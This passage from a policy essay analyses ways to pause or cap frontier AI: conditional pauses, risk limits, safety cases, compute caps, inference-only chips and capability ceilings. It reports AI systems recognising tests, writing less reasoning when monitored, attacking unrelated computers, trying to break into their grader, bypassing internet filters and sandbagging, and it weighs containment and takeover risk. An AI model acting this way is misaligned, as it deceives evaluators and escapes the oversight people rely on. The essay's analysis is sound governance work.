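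Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) says testers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, it wrote down much less. Testers rely heavily on both a model's behaviour and its reasoning, so either finding alone would be a problem.

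During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, which draws on METR's investigation. Training against such behaviour may not stop it. Christiano says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

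These findings undermine some tests more than others. A capability threshold depends only on what a model can do, and testers have some ways of bringing out an ability that it doesn't show at first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that if a company made its models underperform on purpose to avoid a restriction, auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the relevant tasks and by using AI to search the company's work for signs that it had trained them to underperform. Testers have no equally direct way to find out how a model would behave if it believed nobody was watching. A developer needs that information mainly at the end of a pause, when it has to show that resuming would be safe.

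### Stopping the work

Once a model passes the threshold, someone has to decide what its developer may still do. The AI Futures Project's simplest answer is to require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. They would keep earning money but have no computing power left for training. This would still leave gaps, because companies could stockpile training data before the pause and human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

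A complete stop on training also hinders the work that is supposed to end the pause. Developers need computing power to test safeguards and study what went wrong, but much of this research could also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, partly because companies will know more about the work than regulators do. It suggests requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that used computing power allotted for safety to improve capabilities would then also help its competitors.

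Under Amodei's outline, a government agency could order a stop by following a defined procedure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already asked for such a power in June, along with protections against officials misusing it. Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgement calls, because risk assessment is too immature. He supports the power anyway, because he would rather have the government weigh the risks of a company's work than leave that to the company.

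The agency would need good information from inside the company. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised. Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully provided it, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. He adds that mandatory testing would change little unless a bad result had consequences.

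### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was one of the first if-then commitments. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

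Karnofsky expected companies to revise their commitments as they learned more about the risks. This revision made the condition for stopping depend on whether the company has a large lead over its rivals, whereas the adequacy of a model's safeguards depends on the model and the company that runs it. In a close race, the new condition would rarely hold, even if the model were dangerous.

Anthropic has since delayed the pre-training of its next model until January, but not because a model passed a threshold. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported. The company will wait longer if it considers its safety and security improvements insufficient by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

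OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. The version adopted in April 2025 requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, which could make known kinds of severe harm easier to cause. Models at the Critical level, which could make new kinds of severe harm possible, need safeguards while still in development. Rodriguez reports that the framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

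GPT-6 Astra has been the framework's most serious test so far. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. It began releasing the model to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

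OpenAI was right to tighten its controls as soon as it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, rather than wait for proof that the model was dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, where it needs to be if tests are unreliable. The release is less reassuring, because according to Rodriguez, OpenAI went ahead after the testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe.

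The next pause began after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later that month, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

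| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What would end it, or did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal Astra work under weaker controls | Critical cyber capability that OpenAI could not rule out | No announced length | Meeting the stricter controls |
| Reinforcement learning for release | Security concerns after the July attack | Two weeks | A decision by OpenAI |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same concerns | Until 28 August | A decision by OpenAI |
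| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | An agent that bypassed its internet restrictions | No end date | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model exceeded its authority | No new date | No announced condition |

The September pause appears to have ended, since Gray Swan has tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders can't check that confidence, and the condition would allow the company to resume even after a superficial repair.

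These cases show that a leading company will interrupt expensive work more than once. They also suggest that incidents can be better triggers than tests, because an agent that breaks out of its restrictions has shown how it acts when it isn't adjusting its behavior to pass a test. However, an incident can trigger a pause only after something has gone wrong. That might be tolerable when an agent sends questions to a chatbot, but not if the first clear incident is irreversible.

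### Limiting risk instead of capability

Capability is only a rough guide to danger. A very capable model may be safe under strong controls, and a weaker one may be dangerous if its weights can be stolen. The AI Futures Project therefore describes a rule that would limit risk directly. Several independent assessors, with the same access to a company as its employees, would estimate the chance that the company's planned work would cause a catastrophe in the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, and the company would have to keep that average below a set maximum.

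The company could choose the cheapest way to meet the limit. It might withdraw a model that auditors had caught misbehaving, or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning humans can follow. It could go ahead with a more capable model if it had a strong safety case for it. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best system if governments could run it well.

To show what a limit might look like, it gives the example of a transition from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. In this example, the transition would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With risk limits, the United States could reduce that chance to around 40% and still stay ahead of China. If three companies are at the frontier, each could take on a risk of roughly 1% per month.

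The arithmetic is correct for an 18-month transition with three companies, which makes 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one throughout is 0.99^54, or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of catastrophe. By the same method, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed corresponds to a risk of about 2.5% per company per month.

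But the 18-month estimate is for development at full speed, and a company that has to keep its risk down will probably take longer. The total risk then rises unless the monthly limit is lowered.

| Length of the transition | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly limit that keeps the total at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 3 years | 66% | 0.47% |
| 5 years | 84% | 0.28% |

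A limit on monthly risk therefore doesn't cap the total risk. If companies take twice as long at the same monthly risk, the total is higher. Slowing down helps only if it cuts the monthly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the transition. The calculation also assumes that the companies' failures are independent. If all three could only fail together, perhaps because they used the same faulty training method, the total risk over 18 months would be only 17%.

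The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the proposed limit, a 1% chance each month of humans permanently losing control over the future, is an enormous risk. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. Spread evenly over a month, the limit is about 14,000 times higher per hour. Even so, the group thinks companies might find it extremely hard to meet, because models would be changing so quickly. Companies would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than anyone expected.

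Nobody could check an estimate of 1% against experience. Aviation regulators have records of millions of flights, but assessors choosing between 0.8% and 5% for a company's risk would never have seen the event they were estimating. Companies would have every reason to press for the lower figure. The AI Futures Project admits that building an institution that can resist such pressure is difficult, and that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. A limit on near-term risk would also do little to encourage research that brings benefits only years later.

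### The argument against relying on safety cases now

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his outline, the AI Futures Project published a more sceptical assessment. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) discusses a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If the auditors aren't convinced, development stops until the company has dealt with their concerns.

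Alek Westover thinks it would be a mistake to rely only on audits of whether deploying a model would directly cause harm, even if auditors could always tell. A company can create danger without deploying anything, for instance if its security is poor and someone steals its research methods. Waiting until the last moment to pause is also risky because pausing may be harder than expected, just as a driver who brakes at the edge of a cliff may find the brakes too weak. A promise to stop later is also hard for other countries to believe, and the delay may leave no time to negotiate.

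Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before, but with official approval. Unclear standards would also make it easier for regulators to favour one company over another.

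These objections apply only partly to Amodei's fifth principle, under which an agency would block a model whose safeguards haven't kept up with its capabilities. The agency could block training and internal use as well as release, so it could act before a dangerous model existed. It would also consider security, and Amodei proposes a waiting period that would apply whether or not anyone had found a danger. But someone would still have to be able to tell whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities. Mowshowitz has a similar doubt about Amodei's promise to stop if nobody could build AI safely, because he finds no explanation of how Anthropic would know that nobody could.

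Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block individual models, because officials can check such a limit without first deciding whether a model is safe. Westover wants temporary restrictions of this kind immediately, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project had warned in an earlier proposal that a system based on risk assessment would need more preparation than the alternatives.

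Westover also mentions the opposite danger, that safety cases might keep development paused for too long. This fits his doubts about the evidence. If nobody can make a convincing case, strict auditors will never approve a dangerous model, and lenient ones will approve it anyway.

### What would justify resuming

In a safety case for a capable model, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try.

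A conditional pause begins when a developer can no longer show that its model is unable to cause serious harm, or soon won't be able to. The developer can still argue that its safeguards would prevent that harm. It might run the model only on isolated computers, have people or weaker AI systems check the model's work, and limit what the model can change. Engineers can test these controls by assuming the model is trying to cause harm and looking for ways it could get around them. Controls that pass these tests can justify resuming without an alignment plan, at least while the model's checkers can understand what it is doing.

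The argument that a model can be safely contained gets weaker as models improve. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test, though they were far short of superintelligence. A superintelligence would presumably find weaknesses that the designers had missed. Its developer would therefore have to show that it is aligned, meaning that it would not try to cause harm.

Tests alone are unlikely to show that a model is safe. Suppose a developer gives a model 300 randomly chosen tasks and it behaves well in all of them. If the tasks are representative of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 1% of the time. If the model recognises a random half of the tests and always behaves well in those, the developer can only be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 2% of the time. More tests would easily fix that, but recognition may not be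 random. A model might fail to notice ordinary tests and recognise exactly those that give it a chance to do serious damage. The developer then couldn't rule out serious misbehaviour, however many tests the model passed. Even a very low rate of misbehaviour might be too high if the action could end human control.

A pause that begins because a model might escape human control has no satisfactory end without an alignment plan. If the government insists on good evidence of alignment, the pause lasts until researchers find a way to provide it, which may take decades or never happen. The pause would then have become a full halt, at least for the most capable models, even though its supporters chose it as a milder measure. If the government doesn't insist on that evidence, the pause ends because a deadline passes, a rival gets closer, the developer repairs the particular fault that caused the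 alarm, or the model does well in evaluations that it may have recognised as tests.

Supporters of conditional pauses have two replies. The first is that the pause itself produces the missing evidence, because researchers can study a dangerous model while nobody is building a worse one. That may happen, but under the more pessimistic assumption in the earlier illustration, a two-year pause would probably end without an alignment method.

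The other reply is that resuming on incomplete evidence can be right. Carlsmith's comparison would allow it when another year of waiting would add more risk than it removed. A government that resumed on those grounds could publish its estimates and say that it was accepting a risk, which is better than presenting a weak safety case as a strong one. But it would still need to estimate how likely the model is to be misaligned, and models have begun to recognise as tests the evaluations that would inform that estimate.

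### Whether misuse thresholds have the same problem

Some thresholds concern what criminals might do with a model, such as attack hospitals or make a biological weapon. For these, the developer needs to stop them from getting the model's help. It can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, check who its customers are, and reserve the most dangerous abilities for a few trusted users.

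A company can hire skilled testers to attack these safeguards much as criminals would, reward them for every success and measure how much time and money they need to get through. The results carry over to real use fairly well, because there is no reason to expect the safeguards to work better against testers than against criminals. Real attackers may be more numerous or more inventive, and a method of evading the filters can spread quickly once someone finds it, but the company can watch for new methods and repair the filters after release. This kind of pause can therefore end on reasonable evidence even if alignment remains unsolved.

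This makes OpenAI's decision to release Astra easier to defend. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI didn't claim that the dangerous ability was gone. A conditional pause is supposed to produce restrictions like these in response to misuse.

Filtering customers' requests does much less about the danger that appeared in July, when OpenAI's agents chose their own targets during an internal test. No criminal had asked for an attack, and a filter would not have stopped them. Cyber capability therefore carries risks of both misuse and misalignment, and safeguards against the first can leave the second almost untouched. A regulator that approved a model because its filters worked would have assessed only the risk of misuse. Filters matter even less for automated AI research, because the main user is the developer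 itself.

Misuse safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing. A safety case for a model with dangerous abilities therefore has to cover theft. Westover points out that security at the leading companies is not yet good enough to keep out determined governments.

A misuse pause can, however, end because the outside world has become harder to attack. While access to the most capable hacking model is restricted, software companies can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, which makes a wider release less dangerous. IFP wants resources to go into this kind of resilience, but warns that the approach may not work everywhere, because in some fields, possibly including biology, attackers may gain abilities faster than anyone can build defences.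 In those fields, a developer might have to restrict the dangerous ability indefinitely, though it could still release a model without it.

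## Limits on the computing power used for training

A conditional pause depends on unreliable tests of what a model can do, but a compute cap doesn't. An inspector can estimate the size of a training run before it begins by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each carries out per second and by the length of the run in seconds. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. At 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, a plausible rate for recent AI chips, 100,000 chips would carry out about 1.3 × 10^27 operations (FLOP) in five months.

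Governments can also control who gets the chips, because few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys the machines' mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. The fast memory that AI chips need comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.

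The drawback of these limits is that computing power is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run it would take to produce dangerous abilities.

### Three proposed limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that predates MIRI's. Miotti wrote it while at the AI company Conjecture. Anthony Aguirre set out a third cap in a 2025 essay for the Future of Life Institute, and the *Appendixes* of Keep the Future Human give the details.

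| | MIRI's treaty | Miotti's treaty | Aguirre's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training forbidden above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Oversight begins at | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 10^21 FLOP (safeguards such as outside audits) | 10^25 FLOP (registration) |
| Existing models above the cap | May stay in use | Banned | Banned |
| Limit on running a model | None, though inspectors monitor large clusters | None below the cap | 10^20 FLOP per second |

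Miotti's treaty would ban possessing or using a model above its training compute limit, as well as training one, so countries would have to give up some models they already have. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which would put both above the limit.

MIRI's cap uses the same number but allows people to keep using both models. It would be a freeze for users but still a rollback for developers, who could no longer train anything on the scale of either model.

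Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher and would have allowed a training run 200 times the size of gpt-oss-120B's. Most developers in 2025 were far below it. If the rough estimate for Astra is right, OpenAI, the leading developer, has now reached the cap and would not be allowed to train anything larger.

### What counts towards the limit

A developer may try to match the result of a larger training run while keeping each run below the cap. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, enlarging a model the developer has already trained, and using far more computing power than usual when running the model.

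Aguirre's method of counting would probably catch the first three. He adds up every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the preparation of its training data and the training of any earlier model that helped produce that data. If a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, which researchers call distillation, the large model's training counts too. Trial models that people look at and discard don't count. But to apply the method, an inspector would need a model's full history, which a count of chips doesn't reveal.

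Any cap that leaves larger models in use has to deal with distillation, because developers can still train other models on their outputs, and with further reinforcement learning on the larger models themselves. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which its author wrote as a fellow at MIRI, gives MIRI's separate limit for post-training as 10^23 FLOP. Under that limit, a single post-training run on DeepSeek-R1 could add at most about 2.5% to the computing power already spent on the model.

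### How long a cap lasts

A fixed cap gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. Suppose that, with today's methods, a dangerous model would need *G* times as much computing power as the cap allows. If algorithmic progress divides that requirement by *a* every year, then after *t* years the model needs only *G*/*a*^*t* times the cap. The cap fails when this figure reaches 1, which happens after

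*t* = ln(*G*) / ln(*a*) years.

| Computing power a dangerous model needs today | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 | *a* = 16 | *a* = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the cap | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000,000 times the cap | 12.6 years | 7.7 years | 5.0 years | 3.4 years |

The middle row would apply to MIRI's cap if a model became dangerous at about Astra's scale. With *a* = 3 and no other restriction, someone could legally train a model as capable as Astra after a little over six years.

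The table also shows that a stricter cap adds little time if progress is fast. MIRI's cap is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, which adds 6.3 years if the requirement falls threefold a year but less than two years if it falls sixtyfold.

The usual estimate of *a* is about 3. Scher and colleagues take it from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of how much computing power developers have needed to reach a given level of ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and get about 3.5, which would shorten the 6.3 years to 5.5. Carlsmith uses a halving time of eight months, which is equivalent to an *a* of 2.8 and would lengthen the 6.3 years to 6.6.

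The higher rates in the table are possible, and there is some reason to plan for them. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running a model that reaches a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, or by a weighted average of 27 if one outlying set of results is left out. But these figures measure the cost of using models, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips. Another part comes from developers training small models for longer than would be efficient, which uses more computing power in training but saves it when the models are run. The computing power needed for training has therefore probably fallen more slowly than these prices.

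Past rates may also be a poor guide to what happens under a cap. Developers who couldn't train larger models would have more reason to look for better methods, which might offset the slowdown that Carlsmith expects during a pause.

### Why MIRI would also restrict research

A government could lower the cap every year. Miotti's treaty requires a conference at least once a year to review the limits, which are expected to fall as algorithms improve. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap for the same reason, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

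To hold capability constant, the cap has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the chip cluster that inspectors have to find shrinks to a third of its size each year. MIRI's draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip carried out 10^15 useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the threshold for monitoring and two years to reach the threshold for the ban. After two and a half years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms, one chip could do the work that originally took 16.

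If the cap kept falling, it would eventually apply to home computers. A computer with a powerful graphics card might carry out 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. A cap that started at 10^24 operations and fell by two-thirds each year would reach that level in a little over five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

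They therefore want to reduce *a* itself. If research restrictions cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a cap with a thousandfold margin would last 17 years, and at 1.2-fold it would last 38 years.

The restrictions would also guard against another sudden advance like the transformer. Such an advance would make any cap, however strict, stop being effective nearly two years sooner. Scher and colleagues also worry about forms of AI that don't depend on deep learning, the method behind today's models, because these might need so little computing power that a cap would barely affect them.

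Under MIRI's plan, governments would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, possibly from a published list, and an unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues think the ban is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. That number could grow if AI systems become able to do the same research, and inspectors could not monitor those systems by interviewing them about their past work.

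### What slower growth in computing power would do

The duration formula treats algorithmic progress as independent of chips. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a shortage of computing power could slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill and colleagues model this effect, using METR's time horizon as their measure of ability.

In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power, and new ideas may get harder to find. Eventually, the algorithms' growth rate settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computing power for experiments. Because time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If computing power for research grows half as fast, the time horizon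 takes twice as long to double.

One analysis reconstructed OpenAI's research computing from the company's tax filings and estimates by Epoch AI, then applied OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030. On those projections, growth in research computing slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Effect of slower growth in computing power |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks that take a person one month, at 50% reliability | Arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 |
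| The same tasks at 80% reliability | Arrives seven years later than the trend suggests |

The delay is longer for the second milestone because it was further off to begin with, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

To check the theory, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so the comparison isolates the effect of computing power. The theory predicts that plotting both quantities on logarithmic scales gives a straight line, with the same slope for each family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had trained the models. The paper does not present this as decisive, because the evidence comes from only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

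The forecast's central assumption is that a shortage of chips holds back algorithmic research more than a shortage of researchers does. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips. If automated researchers could get much more out of each experiment, the actual delays would be shorter than projected. The forecast also starts from a seven-month doubling time, and the more recent estimate of four months would make every projected date earlier.

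Even if the model is right, its results don't apply directly to a cap on single training runs. The projected slowdown affects all of a company's research computing, but under such a cap the company could still buy more chips for experiments. By the paper's equations, algorithms would then keep improving and time horizons would keep growing, though more slowly. This is one reason some people prefer to limit a company's total research computing.

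### The chips that build up under a cap

A cap on training doesn't stop chip production. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the stock of computing power doubles every six months during a pause. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Two years later, it would need less than six months. These figures are illustrative, but the trend is hard to avoid because each new chip shortens the time it would take to train a forbidden model after deciding to break the cap.

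The same chips allow faster progress when the cap ends legally, but it is unclear whether this makes the delay dangerous. In Gan's earlier model of a single developer, a 12-month pause early in the transition to very capable AI adds a little risk during the pause and removes about seven times as much afterwards, partly because the developer spends fewer months at each of the later, more dangerous capability levels. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month raises the total risk. The benefit of the early pause depends on doubling the speed of progress no more than doubling the danger per month. If the danger rises by more than that, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

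There is also little historical evidence. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no other technology that had jumped forward in this way after being held back.

### Chips that cannot train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" to stop the build-up of computing power for training. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more.

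Inference, which means using a trained model to answer questions, only requires a chip to run the model forwards. Training also requires the chip to calculate how each weight should change and then update it. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that only training needs. Manufacturers could also design the chip to run only models that had passed a safety standard.

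One version goes further and builds an approved model's weights into the chip. The Toronto startup Taalas already sells something similar. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the startup's HC1 chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, and Taalas says it produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user. Such chips are a poor investment today because better models soon make the built-in one outdated, but during a pause they would stay useful for years.

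Replacing the world's AI chips would take time, and in the meantime governments would have to find the old ones and make sure nobody used them for training. One method is to slow the connections between server racks, because chips in a large training run must constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions mainly sends out text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests replacing the fast cables, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with connections that carry 100 megabytes per second, or 4,000 times less. Devices attached to the cables could verify an even lower limit.

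The plan rests on several assumptions:

- The United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has done so.
- Governments keep control of the supply chain, and no country manages to build a complete one of its own.
- They find nearly all the existing chips. Fithian expects purchase and tax records to help, since a business that hides its chips from the tax authorities loses a large deduction.
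- Training doesn't become efficient too quickly.

Whether a decade is realistic depends on the last assumption. Fithian compares cheating on this scale to stealing an entire museum collection, since a frontier run now takes more than 100,000 chips. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years, and a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need two. Even if a dangerous model took 100 times as much computing power as Astra, the chips required would fall from 10 million to about 170, which a country could easily hide. With a 1.5-fold yearly improvement, it would still take about 170,000 chips.

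Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the pause depends on gains in training efficiency. Their design should slow those gains because researchers would have little to run experiments on once the old chips were gone, whereas an ordinary compute cap lets them run as many small experiments as they like. AI systems trying to improve their own training would face the same obstacle. The proposal would allow some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would have to declare their work. The preserves would need strict limits to keep algorithmic progress from moving there.

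The English version of the op-ed, in Mint, concedes other weaknesses. American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for a long agreement. Without a thorough count of existing chips, countries might not trust the pause enough to keep to it. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories closely, and the companies whose models won approval could become privileged monopolies. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be getting governments to want a pause.

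There are also technical doubts. The HC1 accepts small files of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour, so fixing the main weights in the chip doesn't completely fix what the model does. Each chip also holds only 8 billion weights, far too few for a frontier model. A model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips working together, though newer manufacturing methods could reduce that number.

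Today's specialised inference hardware doesn't replace training-capable chips. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains that the newest systems divide inference into two stages. General-purpose chips, which can also train models, process the user's prompt, and specialised chips then generate the answer. Enforcing a pause through hardware would require a chip that processes prompts just as well but can't train models.

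### More computing power at the time of use

A model can often do better if it gets more computing power when it answers, because it can reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best. Existing laws take little account of this. Every set of rules that *Beyond Training* compares imposes duties based on the computing power used for training, and none imposes them based on the computing power used to answer.

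According to *Beyond Training*, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP might reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training if the developer used more computing power to run it. In the duration formula, that would divide *G* by 100 and shorten the cap's duration by 4.2 years, assuming a threefold yearly improvement.

Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest a smaller effect. On a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed about 14 times as many tokens as models trained with 10^25 FLOP to reach the same score (1.6 million compared with 111,300). He also found that every group of models stopped improving after a certain amount of extra reasoning, and that those trained with more computing power scored higher at any given number of tokens.

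On harder problems, extra reasoning was a worse substitute for training compute. On a benchmark of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120B gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller gpt-oss-20B. Cyberattacks and AI research are also long and difficult tasks, so a training cap may limit dangerous abilities more than its effect on exam questions suggests. But on most of the benchmarks studied, newer models can use more reasoning before they stop improving.

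Developers can also put the extra computing power back into training. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend heavily on whether companies use it for customers or for internal training. For internal training, a model could reason at length about difficult problems, and the developer could then train a successor of the same size to reach the good answers more directly. The successor would produce better answers for the next round. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't tell from public data whether companies do this at scale, but he notes that it becomes more attractive as models get cheaper to run. A cap that counted only the final training run would miss most of the computing power involved.

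Aguirre's limit on running a model, 10^20 FLOP per second, addresses part of the problem. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about 100,000 chips running one system, so the limit would prevent only the most extreme cases. A company could also still run many separate copies.

The chips that trained a frontier model can afterwards run many copies of it. Amodei has put the figure in the millions, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power to perform well, the same chips could run only 1% as many. A training cap doesn't limit the number of copies and may even increase it, because a company that can't train a larger model has more chips left to run the one it has. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore treats limits on training as much less useful once a dangerous model exists.

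## Ceilings on capability below superintelligence

Some proposals would set a ceiling on capability instead of computing power, which is only a stand-in for what a model can do. People would plan to stay at that ceiling, possibly for years. A conditional pause also begins at a set level, but its supporters expect developers to fix a problem and carry on.

Keeping AI below superintelligence need not mean giving up much of its benefit. Semafor's reviewer of one such plan thinks today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now, because most of the gains still depend on building more data centres and infrastructure.

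### Four places to put the ceiling

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Three proposals followed in 2026, all more detailed. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, describes an agreement between the United States and China. The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw superintelligence in the United States. In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman ask developers to agree on "evolving limits".

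| Proposal | Where the ceiling lies | When it applies | What lifts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 statement | Below AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | At once | Broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Plan A | At the level of top human experts | When AI reaches that level, in 2035 in the scenario | Enough progress on alignment, in 2040 in the scenario |
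| Sanders–Casar bill | Below AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | When the bill becomes law | Nothing |
| OpenAI's essay | Some distance above human intelligence, not yet chosen | When developers agree on it | It rises as safety methods and human abilities improve |

Plan A is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. Without government action, developers in the scenario would have built superintelligence in 2030. Instead, the two governments regulate frontier development jointly, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal. Half of the ten-year delay comes from the five-year pause at expert level and half from slower progress towards that level. If alignment is still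 unsolved in 2040, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely. It therefore avoids the main weakness of a pause with a fixed end date, provided both governments keep to the agreement.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

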